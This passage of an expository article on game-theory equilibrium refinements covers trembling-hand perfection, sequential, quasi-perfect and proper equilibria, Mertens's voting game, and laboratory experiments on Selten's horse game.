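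Other trembles lead to other members of the (1, 1, 1) family. Let η₁ and η₂ be the minimum probabilities with which players 1 and 2 go left. Player 3 is indifferent when player 2 goes left with probability 2η₁/(1 − η₁). If η₂ is larger than this, a left move is so likely to be player 2's that player 3 goes left as often as possible, and p₃ goes to zero in the limit. If η₂ is smaller, the argument for equal trembles applies and p₃ is 1/4. If η₂ equals this value, player 3 is indifferent even when player 2 goes left only by mistake, so any p₃ between player 3's minimum and 1/4 gives an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

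Every equilibrium in the (1, 1, 1) family is therefore perfect, but most of them require an exact ratio between the players' error rates. For example, a plan to go right with probability 0.1 requires player 2's error rate to be a specific multiple of player 1's, close to two.

No trembles support the (3, 2, 2) equilibria. When p₃ is close to 1 and player 1 goes right with any positive probability, player 2's only best reply is to go left. In the perturbed games, p₂ therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas these equilibria require it to be at least 1/3.

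### A separate agent for every information set

Each player in Selten's horse has only one information set, so a slip in a plan is the same as a slip in a move. The two differ when a player has several information sets. In the strategic form, a tremble replaces the player's complete plan with another. In Selten's treatment of game trees, a tremble affects the choice at only one information set and does not change the probability of a later slip.

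To define this precisely, Selten introduced the agent normal form, a table with a separate player, called an agent, for every information set in the tree. Each agent chooses among the moves available at its information set and receives the payoff of the player to whom that set belongs. Van Damme describes the result as replacing each player with a team of identically motivated agents. A perfect equilibrium of the tree is defined as a perfect equilibrium of this table, so the existence proof for tables also covers trees.

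The agents of one player randomise independently, and together their choices form a behaviour strategy, which assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set. A mixed strategy is a distribution over complete plans, so it can link a player's choices at different information sets. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability, whatever the opponents do.

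The abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* gives Selten's reason for the new table. The normal form does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect, so for this purpose it is "an inadequate representation of the extensive form".

The two-product market game illustrates the problem. When the incumbent earns 2 from fighting a weak product, (stay out, fight) is a perfect equilibrium of the payoff table, but only because weak entry may be the more likely mistake.

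In the game tree, the entrant first decides whether to enter, then chooses its product at the same time as the incumbent chooses its response. One agent decides on entry and a second picks the product. The strong product earns the entrant more against either response, so the second agent picks the weak one only by mistake, even when entry was a mistake. If each agent slips with probability 0.01, weak entry has probability 0.0001 and strong entry 0.0099. These mistakes add only 0.0002 to the incumbent's expected payoff if it fights, and 0.01 if it acquiesces. The incumbent therefore acquiesces and the entrant enters with the strong product, which is the only perfect equilibrium of the tree. An equilibrium can thus be perfect in the table but not even subgame perfect in the tree.

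The example also counts against Selten's definition. If the entrant picks one of the three rows in a single move, it has only one agent, and (stay out, fight) is perfect again. So splitting the decision into two steps changes the prediction, even though the entrant's possible plans and the payoffs stay the same.

A table of complete plans still contains each player's decision problem because, as van Damme points out, a player can decide in advance what to do at every information set. Myerson's stricter concept, proper equilibrium, is defined on the table alone, and every proper equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some subgame perfect equilibrium in any tree with that table. On this view, the problem is that trembling-hand perfection, when applied to the table, allows implausible trembles over plans.

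### Distrusting one's own next move

Trembles at single moves create a different problem, because players then have to allow for their own future mistakes. In one small game, player 1 can make a decision or hand it to player 2. A good choice gives both players a payoff of 1, and a bad choice gives both 0. Van Damme uses a slightly different version of this game.

| | Player 2 would choose well | Player 2 would choose badly |
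|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, choose well | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Keep, choose badly | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by keeping the decision and choosing well. Handing it over earns at most 1 and may earn 0, so it is weakly dominated and cannot be part of a perfect equilibrium of the table.

In the agent normal form, player 1 has one agent who chooses whether to keep the decision or hand it to player 2, and another who makes the decision if it is kept. Suppose the second agent chooses badly with probability 0.02 and player 2 with probability 0.01. The first agent then expects 0.98 from keeping the decision and 0.99 from handing it over. Handing over remains better as both error rates shrink to zero in the same ratio, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium of the tree.

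Neither normal-form perfection nor extensive-form perfection implies the other. An equilibrium that survives trembles over whole plans can include a threat that would be irrational to carry out, and one that survives trembles at individual moves can include a weakly dominated strategy.

### Beliefs in place of trembles

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium, another way to rule out irrational plans at unreached information sets. It specifies what each player would believe on reaching an information set. A belief assigns a probability to every decision point in the set, so the player can calculate the expected payoff of each move even if they had expected never to reach the set.

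A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy profile and a system of beliefs. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that at every information set the player's plan from there on maximises their expected payoff, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. This means that, for some sequence of completely mixed strategy profiles converging to the equilibrium strategies, the probability of each point, given that play has reached its information set, converges to the belief about that point.

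In the horse, let μ be player 3's belief that player 1 went left. Player 3 expects 2μ from going right and 1 − μ from going left, so player 3 is indifferent when μ = 1/3. With that belief, every equilibrium in the (1, 1, 1) family is sequentially rational. The belief is also consistent, because player 2's slips can be twice as likely as player 1's in the limit. The (3, 2, 2) equilibria fail because player 2 would get 4 instead of 1 by going left, and player 2's information set holds a single point, so there is no belief to adjust. In this game the sequential equilibria are exactly the perfect ones.

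Perfection requires each intended move to be a best reply while the others are still trembling, whereas sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to derive beliefs and requires the strategies to be optimal in the limit. Every perfect equilibrium is therefore sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. But if the two firms in the entry game choose simultaneously, (stay out, fight) is sequential without being perfect, because the incumbent's two responses give it the same payoff in the limit. More generally, every Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous game is sequential, even if it uses weakly dominated strategies.

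Differences between perfect and sequential equilibria depend on ties in payoffs. In 1994 Lawrence Blume and William Zame completed the proof that, for any game tree, the two coincide for almost all payoffs at its end points. Pimienta and Shen (2010) explain why in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*. Kreps and Wilson had shown that a sequential equilibrium is a limit of trembling profiles whose intended moves are optimal for payoffs close to the true ones. Perfection requires those moves to be optimal for the true payoffs. The two concepts can therefore differ only where an arbitrarily small change in payoffs makes equilibria suddenly appear or vanish. Polynomial equations and inequalities define all the sets involved, and for such sets this happens only at exceptional payoffs.

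The game of handing over a decision is exceptional in this sense, because player 1 gets 1 from a good choice whoever makes it. If player 1 got 1.01 when player 2 chose well, handing over would be right under both concepts, and if player 1 got 0.99, it would be wrong under both. In the horse, by contrast, the imperfect family survives small changes in the payoffs, and sequential equilibrium still rules it out. So perfection goes beyond sequential equilibrium mainly by breaking ties.

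Consistency is harder to justify than sequential rationality. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about how everyone has been playing and derives beliefs from it. They thought that all consistent beliefs could be explained this way. Kreps and Garey Ramey showed in 1987 that some cannot, and that in some games no equilibrium has beliefs that are both consistent and derived from such a hypothesis.

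van Damme thinks the fault lies with the story about new hypotheses. Rational players who can foresee the whole game should have no reason to reassess it halfway through. And a player who did adopt a new hypothesis should presumably choose a best reply to it, whereas sequential rationality has them go on responding to the original strategies. In applied work, where a suitable sequence of trembles can be hard to construct, economists often use a looser concept called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires beliefs to follow from the strategies only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability.

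Handing over the decision is a dominated strategy, yet it is part of a perfect equilibrium of the tree. Perfect equilibria therefore don't always avoid dominated strategies, although it was once common to prefer them to sequential equilibria for that reason. Harsanyi and Selten gave this argument in their 1988 book, citing Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Mertens, one of the four authors involved, later remarked that they "should have known better". Blume and Meier (2019) quote the remark in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*.

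### Mertens's voting game

The game of handing over a decision does have a perfect equilibrium in which player 1 keeps the decision. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, went further by constructing a two-player game in which each player has a dominant strategy, but the equilibrium in those strategies is not perfect in the game tree.

Two players each receive 1 if a simple task is done correctly and 0 otherwise. Each secretly votes for one of the two to do it. If they vote for the same person, that person does the task. If each votes for themselves, a fair coin decides who does it. If each votes for the other, the task is done correctly without either of them. A player who has to do the task does not learn whether the votes or the coin decided.

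Doing the task correctly is obviously better than doing it wrong, so players get it wrong only by mistake. Let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 do so. The expected payoff, which is the same for both players, is:

| | Player 2 votes for player 1 | Player 2 votes for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for player 1 | 1 − e₁ | 1 − (e₁ + e₂)/2 |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 1 | 1 − e₂ |

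Suppose player 1 is sure of doing the task correctly, so that e₁ = 0. If player 2 votes for player 1, either vote earns player 1 a payoff of 1. If player 2 votes for player 2, player 1 earns 1 − e₂/2 by voting for player 1 and 1 − e₂ by voting for player 2. Voting for oneself and then doing the task correctly is therefore never worse, and it is better in the second case if player 2 might get the task wrong. The same is true for player 2, so it seems sensible to recommend that both vote for themselves.

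Selten's definition requires both error rates to be positive. If e₁ is at least as large as e₂, voting for player 2 is at least as good for player 1 in the right-hand column and strictly better in the left-hand one. Votes tremble too, so player 2 votes for player 1 with positive probability, and player 1 should therefore vote for player 2. If e₂ is at least as large as e₁, player 2 should vote for player 1 by the same argument. At least one of these conditions holds in every perturbed game, so in every perfect equilibrium of the tree, at least one player votes for the other with certainty, which is a weakly dominated choice.

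Making the mistakes rarer does not help, because only their relative probabilities matter. If both players get the task wrong one time in a million, each should still vote for the other. This result comes from the perturbed game's implicit assumption that the players agree on how error-prone each of them is. At least one player must then consider themselves at least as likely to make a mistake as the other.

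This game also depends on ties, since the players don't care who does the task. But the ties come from the situation the game models, and people who share a goal often don't care which of them achieves it. The rarity of such ties among all possible payoffs is therefore a weak reason to ignore the example.

### Allowing only for other people's mistakes

Van Damme had already proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984, which avoids this result. Under this concept, players allow for small mistakes by their opponents, past and future, but assume that they themselves will carry out their plans from now on.

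Pimienta and Shen define quasi-perfect equilibrium by comparing the moves available at an information set. They value each move by the payoff of the best complete plan that starts with it, against completely mixed strategies of the opponents. If one move has a lower value than another, the player may choose the worse move with probability at most ε. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of strategy profiles that meet this condition as ε goes to zero.

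In Selten's definition, each agent compares moves on the assumption that the player's later agents will tremble, whereas van Damme's definition assumes that the player's own later play will be optimal. In the game of handing over a decision, player 1 now compares a certain payoff of 1 from keeping the decision with an expected payoff below 1 from handing it over, and keeps it. In the voting game, each player sets their own error rate to zero and the other's above zero, so both vote for themselves. Each therefore assumes the other is more prone to error, and they cannot both be right if the error rates are facts about the players. These assumptions are less strange if trembles express a player's doubt about other people.

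Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, so it contains no irrational threats. It is also perfect in the table, so it contains no weakly dominated strategies. Mertens concluded that, "by some irony of terminology", quasi-perfection was far superior to perfection itself. Pimienta and Shen proved that for almost all payoffs, the quasi-perfect equilibria coincide with the sequential and perfect ones.

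Blume and Meier object that quasi-perfection lets a player be too sure of their own future play. In their example, a single player can take a payoff of 1 at once or continue to a second decision, where one option pays 1 and the other pays 0. Quasi-perfection permits continuing, since a player who makes no mistakes gets 1 either way. But if mistakes are possible, continuing risks a payoff of 0 with no chance of gaining more than 1. Selten's definition correctly rules out continuing, because the player expects slightly less than 1 from it.

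Their remedy is to have players allow for their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than anyone else's. The formal definition holds the other players' trembles fixed while each player's own trembles go to zero, and only then lets the others' trembles go to zero. The limit is a "perfect quasi-perfect" equilibrium, and every finite tree with perfect recall has one. In this equilibrium, the single player takes the 1 at once, and the player who could hand over a decision keeps it. No equilibrium of this kind uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in either the table of plans or the agent normal form.

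A quasi-perfect equilibrium need not be perfect in Selten's sense. In the voting game, no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so no solution concept can require both properties and still have a solution in every game.

### Computing equilibria with minimum probabilities

These distinctions matter when writing game-playing programs. Farina (2021), in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, gives an example in which player 1 can quit or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should quit, so player 2 can plan either guess in a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, a program that guesses "not the ace" expects about $981, while one that guesses "the ace" expects about $19.

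To avoid such plans, programs impose minimum probabilities and look for the limit of the resulting equilibria as those minimums go to zero. They usually store a strategy as the probability of each sequence of a player's own moves. For Selten's perfect equilibrium, every move must have probability at least ε at its information set, so a sequence must be at least ε times as likely as the same sequence without its last move. For quasi-perfect equilibrium, a sequence of k moves must have probability at least εᵏ.

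Farina shows that requiring the same minimum probability for every sequence, though simpler, can go wrong. In a simplified version of the example, player 1 can take 2 at once or let player 2 move. Player 2 can then end the game with 0 for both, or give player 1 a choice between gaining 1 and losing 2, with player 2 receiving the opposite amount. Player 1 wants to let player 2 move as rarely as possible. But both sequences that end in player 1's later choice need probability ε, so player 1 lets player 2 move with probability 2ε and splits it evenly between gaining 1 and losing 2. Player 2 therefore offers the choice, expecting to gain 1/2. The even split and player 2's offer persist however small ε becomes, so the limit is not even subgame perfect.

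As with games written as tables, linear programming finds either kind of equilibrium in polynomial time if two players have directly opposed interests. But an ε small enough to guarantee the exact limit is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The practical method starts with a larger ε, solves the program, and checks whether the same form of solution stays optimal for every smaller ε. If it doesn't, the method reduces ε, for example by a factor of 1,000, and repeats. According to Farina, this is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

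Correlation makes the problem easier when there are more players. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) adds a mediator who privately recommends a move to each player on each of their turns. Players may slip when they follow the advice, and following it must be a perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game. A computer can find such recommendations in polynomial time for any number of players.

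## How people play Selten's three-player game

In Selten's horse, the equilibria that trembles eliminate give all three players higher payoffs than the ones that survive. Selten tested the game in the laboratory with Tibor Neugebauer and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, and worked on the project until his death. They expected to find evidence for perfect equilibrium but found very little.

The imperfect outcome, (3, 2, 2), occurs when player 1 goes left and player 3 goes right. The perfect outcome, (1, 1, 1), occurs when players 1 and 2 both go right.

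### The experiment

Between 2010 and 2021, Neugebauer and colleagues ran sessions with 378 subjects at the University of Magdeburg. Each subject kept the same role throughout. A single play shows only whether somebody went left or right, not with what probability, so each period consisted of 100 automated plays. Subjects chose how many times out of 100 they would go right, and the computer randomized the order. They then saw a histogram of the outcomes, from which they could roughly infer what the other two players had chosen.

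In the short sessions, 162 "strangers" played 50 periods in groups of nine, with three people in each role, and the computer reshuffled the trios every period. The long sessions lasted two hours, or between 111 and 230 periods. Their subjects were 162 other strangers and 54 "partners", who stayed in the same trio. Each of the three conditions had 18 independent groups.

Half the groups in each condition earned their average payoff over the 100 plays, and the other half earned the payoff from one play drawn at random. The payment method made no significant difference to the outcomes, so the table combines the two halves. All figures are percentages.

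| | Short, strangers | Long, strangers | Long, partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (3, 2, 2) | 36.8 | 40.9 | 73.4 |
| Outcome (1, 1, 1) | 16.9 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Player 1 always goes left | 25.9 | 22.9 | 57.2 |
| Player 1 always goes right | 16.6 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Player 2 always goes left | 39.5 | 30.6 | 46.1 |
| Player 2 always goes right | 12.7 | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| Player 3 always goes right | 28.9 | 33.2 | 65.9 |
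| Player 3 goes right at most a quarter of the time | 14.9 | 16.0 | 9.4 |

If everyone had chosen by coin toss, each of the two outcomes would have occurred 25% of the time, so the perfect outcome was rarer than under random play. In an earlier version of the paper, Neugebauer and colleagues report that (3, 2, 2) was significantly more common than (1, 1, 1) in the short sessions (p = 0.010). Partners reached (3, 2, 2) significantly more often than the long-session strangers did (p = 0.001), and (1, 1, 1) significantly less often (p = 0.002).

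The equilibria Selten rejected require player 2 to plan to go right at least a third of the time. About 60% of player 2's choices fell below that, compared with the third expected if subjects had picked a number at random, so the frequency of (3, 2, 2) does not mean that people played those equilibria. Player 2's most common plan was to always go left, which is what Selten thought a sensible player 2 would do when player 3 was likely to go right. Complete equilibrium profiles, perfect or imperfect, made up only 3 to 4% of play among strangers and about 20% among partners (16% imperfect and 4% perfect).

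Player 2 mostly behaved as Selten's argument requires. But the group did not reach the perfect equilibrium, because player 1 rarely went right every time and player 3 rarely switched to left.

### Impulse response dynamics

Neugebauer and colleagues tested whether the players were heading for the perfect equilibrium and needed more time. They used learning direction theory, which Selten had developed with Rolf Stoecker in the 1980s. According to the theory, players work out after each period which choice would have been best against what the others just did. If they then change their choice, they are more likely to move towards that option than away from it. Selten compared this to an archer who misses a tree trunk to the right and therefore aims further left.

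In the short sessions, 70 to 76% of subjects in each role made more changes in the predicted direction than in the opposite direction. The clearest exception was among partners in the role of player 3, where only 6 of 18 subjects did.

The theory predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Impulse response dynamics add a fixed step size. In every period, each player's probability of going right moves by 0.01 towards the option that would have given the higher payoff. The probability does not change if both options would have given the same payoff or if it is already at its limit.

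Suppose all three players start by going right half the time. Player 3 expects 1.25 from going right and 0.5 from going left, so player 3 starts going right more often. Player 2 does better by going left whenever player 3 goes right more than a quarter of the time, so player 2 starts going right less often. Player 1 expects 1.5 from either direction, so player 1's probability of going right doesn't change for one period. After that, the changes in the other players' probabilities make going right slightly better for player 1.

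After about two dozen periods, players 1 and 3 each go right nearly three-quarters of the time and player 2 about a quarter of the time. So many of player 3's turns now follow a left move by player 2 that left has become the better guess, and player 3 starts going left more often. Players 1 and 2 continue in the same direction until player 1 always goes right and player 2 always goes left. Once player 3 goes right less than a quarter of the time, player 2 starts going right more often and takes another hundred periods to move from always going left to always going right. The process stops when players 1 and 2 always go right and player 3 always goes left, which is a perfect equilibrium. The whole path takes more than 160 periods.

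For most groups in the short sessions, simulations that started from the subjects' first choices stayed close to their later choices. But the 50 periods covered only the early part of the path. By the end of them, player 3 was still moving towards right and player 2 towards left, both away from the perfect equilibrium. The good fit was therefore no evidence that the players would later reverse direction.

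These trends did not reverse in the long sessions. Among strangers, player 1 settled into going right about half the time, player 2 between 30 and 40% of the time, and player 3 about 70% of the time. The share of perfect outcomes fell from 18.9% in the first 50 periods to 15.2% in the last 50, a weakly significant decline (p = 0.094). Among partners, player 1 moved towards always going left and player 3 towards always going right.

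Neugebauer and colleagues also simulated reinforcement learning, in which players gradually shift towards options that have paid well. Impulse response matched the observed choices more closely than reinforcement learning did in 11 of 18 groups in the short sessions and in 9 of 18 groups of strangers in the long sessions, but in only 3 of 18 groups of partners.

One reason for the poor fit among partners may be that the rule adjusts player 2's behaviour only according to player 3's choice. Player 2 therefore drifts towards left even if player 1 never goes right, when player 2's choice affects no one's payoff and a real player 2 would have no bad experience to learn from. Selten eliminated the (3, 2, 2) equilibria by likewise requiring player 2 to respond to player 3's choice even when player 2's turn never comes, so the simulation could never have settled at one of them.

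### Quantal response

In quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often, but not always. The parameter λ measures how sensitive their choices are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they make fewer errors. Neugebauer and colleagues traced the predictions as λ rises from 0 and found that the predictions reach the perfect equilibria once λ is about 18. The path looks like a smoothed version of the impulse response path because players in both start from random play and respond to the same payoff differences.

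Quantal response selects the perfect equilibrium only if one follows the solutions continuously from random play, because at high values of λ the equations also have solutions close to a (3, 2, 2) equilibrium. In one such solution, at λ = 18, player 1 goes right only about once in 7,000 plays. Player 2's choice then barely affects player 2's expected payoff, so player 2 goes left and right almost equally often. Since player 2 goes right more than a third of the time, player 1 does best to go left.

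The estimates of λ were far below 18. Among strangers in the long sessions, λ rose from 0.19 in the first ten periods to 1.07 in the last ten. Among partners it fell from 1.65 to 1.17, so there was no sign of errors disappearing with experience.

Low values of λ, however, describe the strangers fairly well. At λ = 1, the overall estimate for the long sessions, the equations give probabilities of going right of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.63 for players 1, 2 and 3, fairly close to where the strangers settled. A model with substantial, lasting errors fits their behaviour much better than one in which errors vanish.

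### Cooperation, or very little reasoning?

Neugebauer and colleagues think that players resisted the perfect equilibrium because other outcomes gave higher payoffs. Suppose player 1 goes right half the time, player 2 always goes left and player 3 always goes right. Their expected payoffs are 3.5, 3 and 1, so nobody does worse than in the perfect equilibrium and two of them do much better. Players 2 and 3 are playing best replies, but player 1 could get 4 by always going right, as long as player 3 did not react. Player 3 would then get nothing and have good reason to switch to left, so a player 1 who thinks ahead may prefer to keep going right only half the time.

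This kind of restraint makes sense only if the players meet again. Partners met every period, and they did not know how many periods there would be because the long sessions ended at a set time. If player 1 began to go right, player 3 would see it in the histogram and could retaliate in the next period. That threat can sustain (3, 2, 2) without an implausible plan by player 2, which would explain why partners reached the outcome so often while player 2 usually planned to go left.

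Even the strangers played with the same people repeatedly. With three people in each role, a given player 1 met a given player 3 in about 17 of the 50 periods, though the subjects did not know the size of their group. Perfect equilibrium, applied to the horse, predicts behavior in a single play. The experiment shows that the prediction fails when people play the game repeatedly, but it doesn't establish whether Selten's refinement failed or the players succeeded in cooperating.

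Level-k models offer a simpler explanation that also fits the strangers' play. In these models, a level-0 player chooses at random and a level-1 player gives the best reply to random play. That reply is left for player 2 and right for player 3, while player 1 is indifferent, so a level-1 group would behave like the cooperative trio above. The best-fitting mixture for strangers was 60 to 65% level-0 players, with nearly all the rest at level 1.

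Neugebauer and colleagues doubt that their subjects reasoned so little, since player 1 may split evenly as a deliberate compromise. The partners' results support this doubt. The model classifies 65 to 75% of partners as choosing at random, yet partners used pure strategies in 65% of their choices, compared with 37% among the long-session strangers. A pure strategy repeats the same choice in all 100 plays, so it is unlikely to come from guessing.

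### A theory that defends the imperfect equilibrium

*Ideal Reactive Equilibrium* (Sadanand, 2019) proposes a concept that doesn't use beliefs at unreached information sets and gives the opposite result from Selten's in the horse game. Starting from a Nash equilibrium, a player considers switching to another option and imagines that one or more of the next players would see the switch, even if the rules hide it. Everyone then adjusts until all are again playing best replies. The player keeps the switch if it leads to a higher payoff for them and otherwise takes it back. An equilibrium is ideal reactive if no switch leads away from it, or if it is part of an endless cycle of switches.

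In *Selten's Horse*, Sadanand and Tsakas (2023) explain that the test for this game amounts to letting every player see all earlier moves and working backwards. If player 1 goes left, player 3 sees this and goes right, so player 1 gets 3. If player 1 goes right and player 2 goes left, player 3 also goes left and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would therefore go right, which would leave player 1 with only 1. So player 1 goes left, and the payoffs are (3, 2, 2).

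They also deny that player 2's plan to go right is an empty threat. There is no equilibrium in which player 2 always goes left, so they think Selten's concept requires too much rationality at a point where the plan does not matter.

This defence is weak because player 3 cannot see what player 1 does. If player 3 will go right, player 1 can go right too, player 2 can go left, and players 1 and 2 each get 4. Under Sadanand's concept, player 1 is discouraged from trying this because player 3 is assumed to respond to the switch, even though the rules hide it from player 3.

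Reversing the order of moves is a way to test the theory. If player 3 moves first and the others can see the move, going right leads to (4, 4, 0) and going left leads to (1, 1, 1). Player 3 would therefore go left, so Sadanand's concept now predicts the perfect outcome, even though the payoff table and its Nash equilibria stay the same.

Sadanand and Tsakas ran both versions of the game at the University of Cyprus with 96 subjects, who rotated through the roles for 50 rounds and made one choice per round. Player 2's payoff in the imperfect outcome was accidentally set to 3 instead of 2, which doesn't change the predictions. In the original order, the imperfect outcome occurred in 241 of 784 plays and the perfect outcome in 120. With player 3 moving first, the imperfect outcome occurred 249 times and the perfect outcome 82 times. The imperfect outcome was significantly more common than the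 perfect one in both versions, and reversing the order did not produce the predicted shift towards the perfect outcome.

The reported frequencies imply that players 1 and 2 each got a payoff of 4 in about 24% of plays in the original order and 31% in the reversed one. Many subjects were therefore taking advantage of the secrecy of their moves, which the theory leaves out. The theory may have succeeded in the original order more because players were drawn to higher payoffs than because they imagined that others could see their moves.

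### Trembles built into the rules

Berninghaus, Güth and Li (2012), in *Approximate Truth of Perfectness*, had 135 students in Jena play a related three-player game with mistakes built into the rules, as in Selten's perturbed game. For each role, a ball drawn from an urn of 27 decided the move. The experimenters fixed 1, 3 or 9 balls of each colour and subjects chose the colours of the rest, so every move had a minimum probability of 1/27, 1/9 or 1/3.

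In the imperfect equilibrium, player 3's plan to use a weakly dominated option deters player 2, and players 1, 2 and 3 receive 15, 10 and 15 euros. In the perfect equilibrium, each receives 5 euros. The perfect options remain the equilibrium choices at all three error rates, so Berninghaus and colleagues expected subjects to choose them more often as errors became rarer.

In the first round, subjects favored the perfect option only when deciding as player 3. They gave it 83% of the balls they controlled when the minimum was 1/27, and 87% when the minimum was 1/3. As player 1 they gave it 23% and 33%, and as player 2 they gave it 21% and 27%. Subjects mostly avoided the dominated option, but as player 2 they mostly did not take advantage of others avoiding it too.

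By choosing the alternative to the perfect option, player 2 gave up about 3 euros on average. With a minimum of 1/27, the perfect option would have earned player 2 about 13 euros on average, while the alternative paid a certain 10. This may have been generosity rather than an error, because the alternative gave the other two players 15 euros each, while the perfect option left player 1 with about 1 euro and player 3 with about 9. Berninghaus and colleagues call the game a worst case for perfection because the imperfect equilibrium pays everybody more.

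In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) removed such motives by having people choose between sums of money for themselves alone. Subjects choosing between two sums picked the smaller one 2.37% of the time, and less often when the difference was greater. Other subjects first chose between two pairs of sums, then took one sum from the pair they had chosen. They picked the pair with the smaller top prize 5.73% of the time.

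These error rates are far too low to explain how people played the horse, although the horse is harder because the best choice depends on what other people do. People who made a wrong first choice were also more than 10 percentage points more likely to make a wrong second choice, mainly because some people are more error-prone than others. Selten's definition leaves out this link because it treats slips as independent.

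## What a tremble stands for

Trembles belong to Selten's theory of perfectly rational players, who have to know how to respond to moves that perfectly rational players would never make. He did not introduce them to describe the mistakes people make. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) thought that explaining human behaviour required a separate theory of limited rationality, and he discussed one with three levels of decision making. The idea of trembles came from Harsanyi, and Selten thanks him for it, according to *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017).

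### Selten's argument

The argument assumes that a theory of rational play must cover moves that nobody makes. In the entry game, the entrant cannot tell whether staying out is right without knowing what the incumbent would do after entry. Selten and Leopold made the general point in 1982 that checking whether a choice is optimal requires examining what would follow from a choice that is not.

The second premise is that rational players do not deviate. "There cannot be any mistakes if the players are absolutely rational," Selten wrote in 1975, in a passage that van Damme quotes. So the theory must specify how a player should respond to a deviation, even though it implies that deviations cannot happen.

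The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested judging such "what if" statements by looking at the most similar possible world in which the condition is true. Selten in effect treats the most similar world as one in which players are almost perfectly rational but occasionally slip. Full rationality is the limit as the slips become rarer.

The first premise is open to dispute. Kohlberg and Mertens thought that requiring a unique choice in every contingency was too demanding, because the best way to play against an irrational opponent depends on how that opponent is irrational. The second premise is close to a definition, but it doesn't imply that rational players are certain of each other's rationality. The conclusion also requires assuming that a slip is the smallest change that would explain a deviation. One could instead keep the players perfectly rational and suppose that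 the game differs slightly from its description. Van Damme shows that the two approaches can give different answers.

### A surprising move as evidence

Selten's slips are momentary and independent, so a player who has just made one is no more likely than before to make another. A version of one of van Damme's examples shows how much depends on this:

| | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
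| Player 1 stops | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 3 | 2 |
| Both continue, player 1 then chooses well | 1 | 3 |
| Both continue, player 1 then chooses badly | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 should stop, because stopping earns a sure 4 and continuing earns at most 3. If player 1 continues anyway, player 2 can take 2 or rely on player 1 to choose 1 over 0. Relying on player 1 is better as long as the chance of a bad choice is below 1/3. With independent trembles, that chance is tiny even after player 1 has made a mistake by continuing, so player 2 should rely on player 1.

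Suppose instead that 1% of the people in player 1's role are confused and toss a coin at every move, while the others slip once in a thousand moves. Out of 100,000 people, 500 confused ones and 99 others continue. A player 1 who has continued therefore has about a 42% chance of choosing badly at the next move, so player 2 should stop. If confusion and slips both become rarer in the same proportion, the chance stays at about 42%, so the limit of this model differs from Selten's.

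Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, asked whether a player in this kind of position should ignore the evidence. He listed four reasons why people might depart from the equilibrium: they may make a mistake, find a full analysis not worth the effort, adjust by intuition because they know the real situation is more uncertain than the model, or have a different view of what is rational. Only the first resembles a tremble, and a different view of rationality would presumably last for the rest of the game.

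Ken Binmore likewise argued that human rationality may differ systematically from perfect rationality, and wanted models of how players think. Reny objected on more logical grounds. Once a player has made a strictly dominated move, everybody's rationality can no longer be common knowledge (known to all, known by all to be known to all, and so on), so a solution concept that relies on this common knowledge cannot guide the next move. Reny proposed requiring a player's plan to be optimal only at information sets that the player's own strategy does not rule out, and letting others believe anything about a player who has deviated. Player 2 in the example could then reasonably either stop or continue.

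One reply is that the objection applies to more than trembles. Van Damme points out that an equilibrium strategy also represents what everyone else expects of the player, and these expectations stay the same throughout the game. Someone who wants player 2 to learn from player 1's first move is therefore objecting to any theory that consists of a single strategy profile.

Kohlberg and Mertens reply that player 2's choice may not matter. Player 1 stops regardless of what player 2 plans to do, so a theory can leave the plan unspecified. But if stopping gave both players a payoff of only 2, player 1 would stop only if player 2 continued at least half the time. The theory would have to specify at least that much about a move that nobody expects, so a weaker form of Selten's first premise still holds.

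A surprising move may also be part of a sensible plan. Suppose player 1 can take an option that gives both players 2, or give it up to play a game in which each player independently chooses one of two meeting places. Meeting at the first place gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, meeting at the second reverses these payoffs, and missing each other gives both 0. In one perfect equilibrium of the tree, player 1 takes the 2 because both would go to the second place. If player 1 unexpectedly gives up the 2, player 2 treats this as a slip and still goes to the second place. But player 1 could get at most 1 there, so a rational player 1 who gave up 2 must be heading for the first place. If player 2 reasons this way and goes there too, player 1 gets 3 and so does better by giving up the 2, which breaks the equilibrium. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, and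 independent trembles allow player 2 to ignore it.

### Errors that do not vanish

Rosenthal also doubted that one can let the chance of error go to zero. In one of his examples, player 1 can take a sum of money or let player 2 decide whether both get nothing or player 1 gets $1 million and player 2 gets $1. If the chance of error goes to zero, player 1 should rely on player 2 whenever the sure sum is less than a million. Most people Rosenthal asked wanted to know more about player 2. When he told them that player 2 was a very sensible person who would remain anonymous, they were always willing to settle for less than a million.

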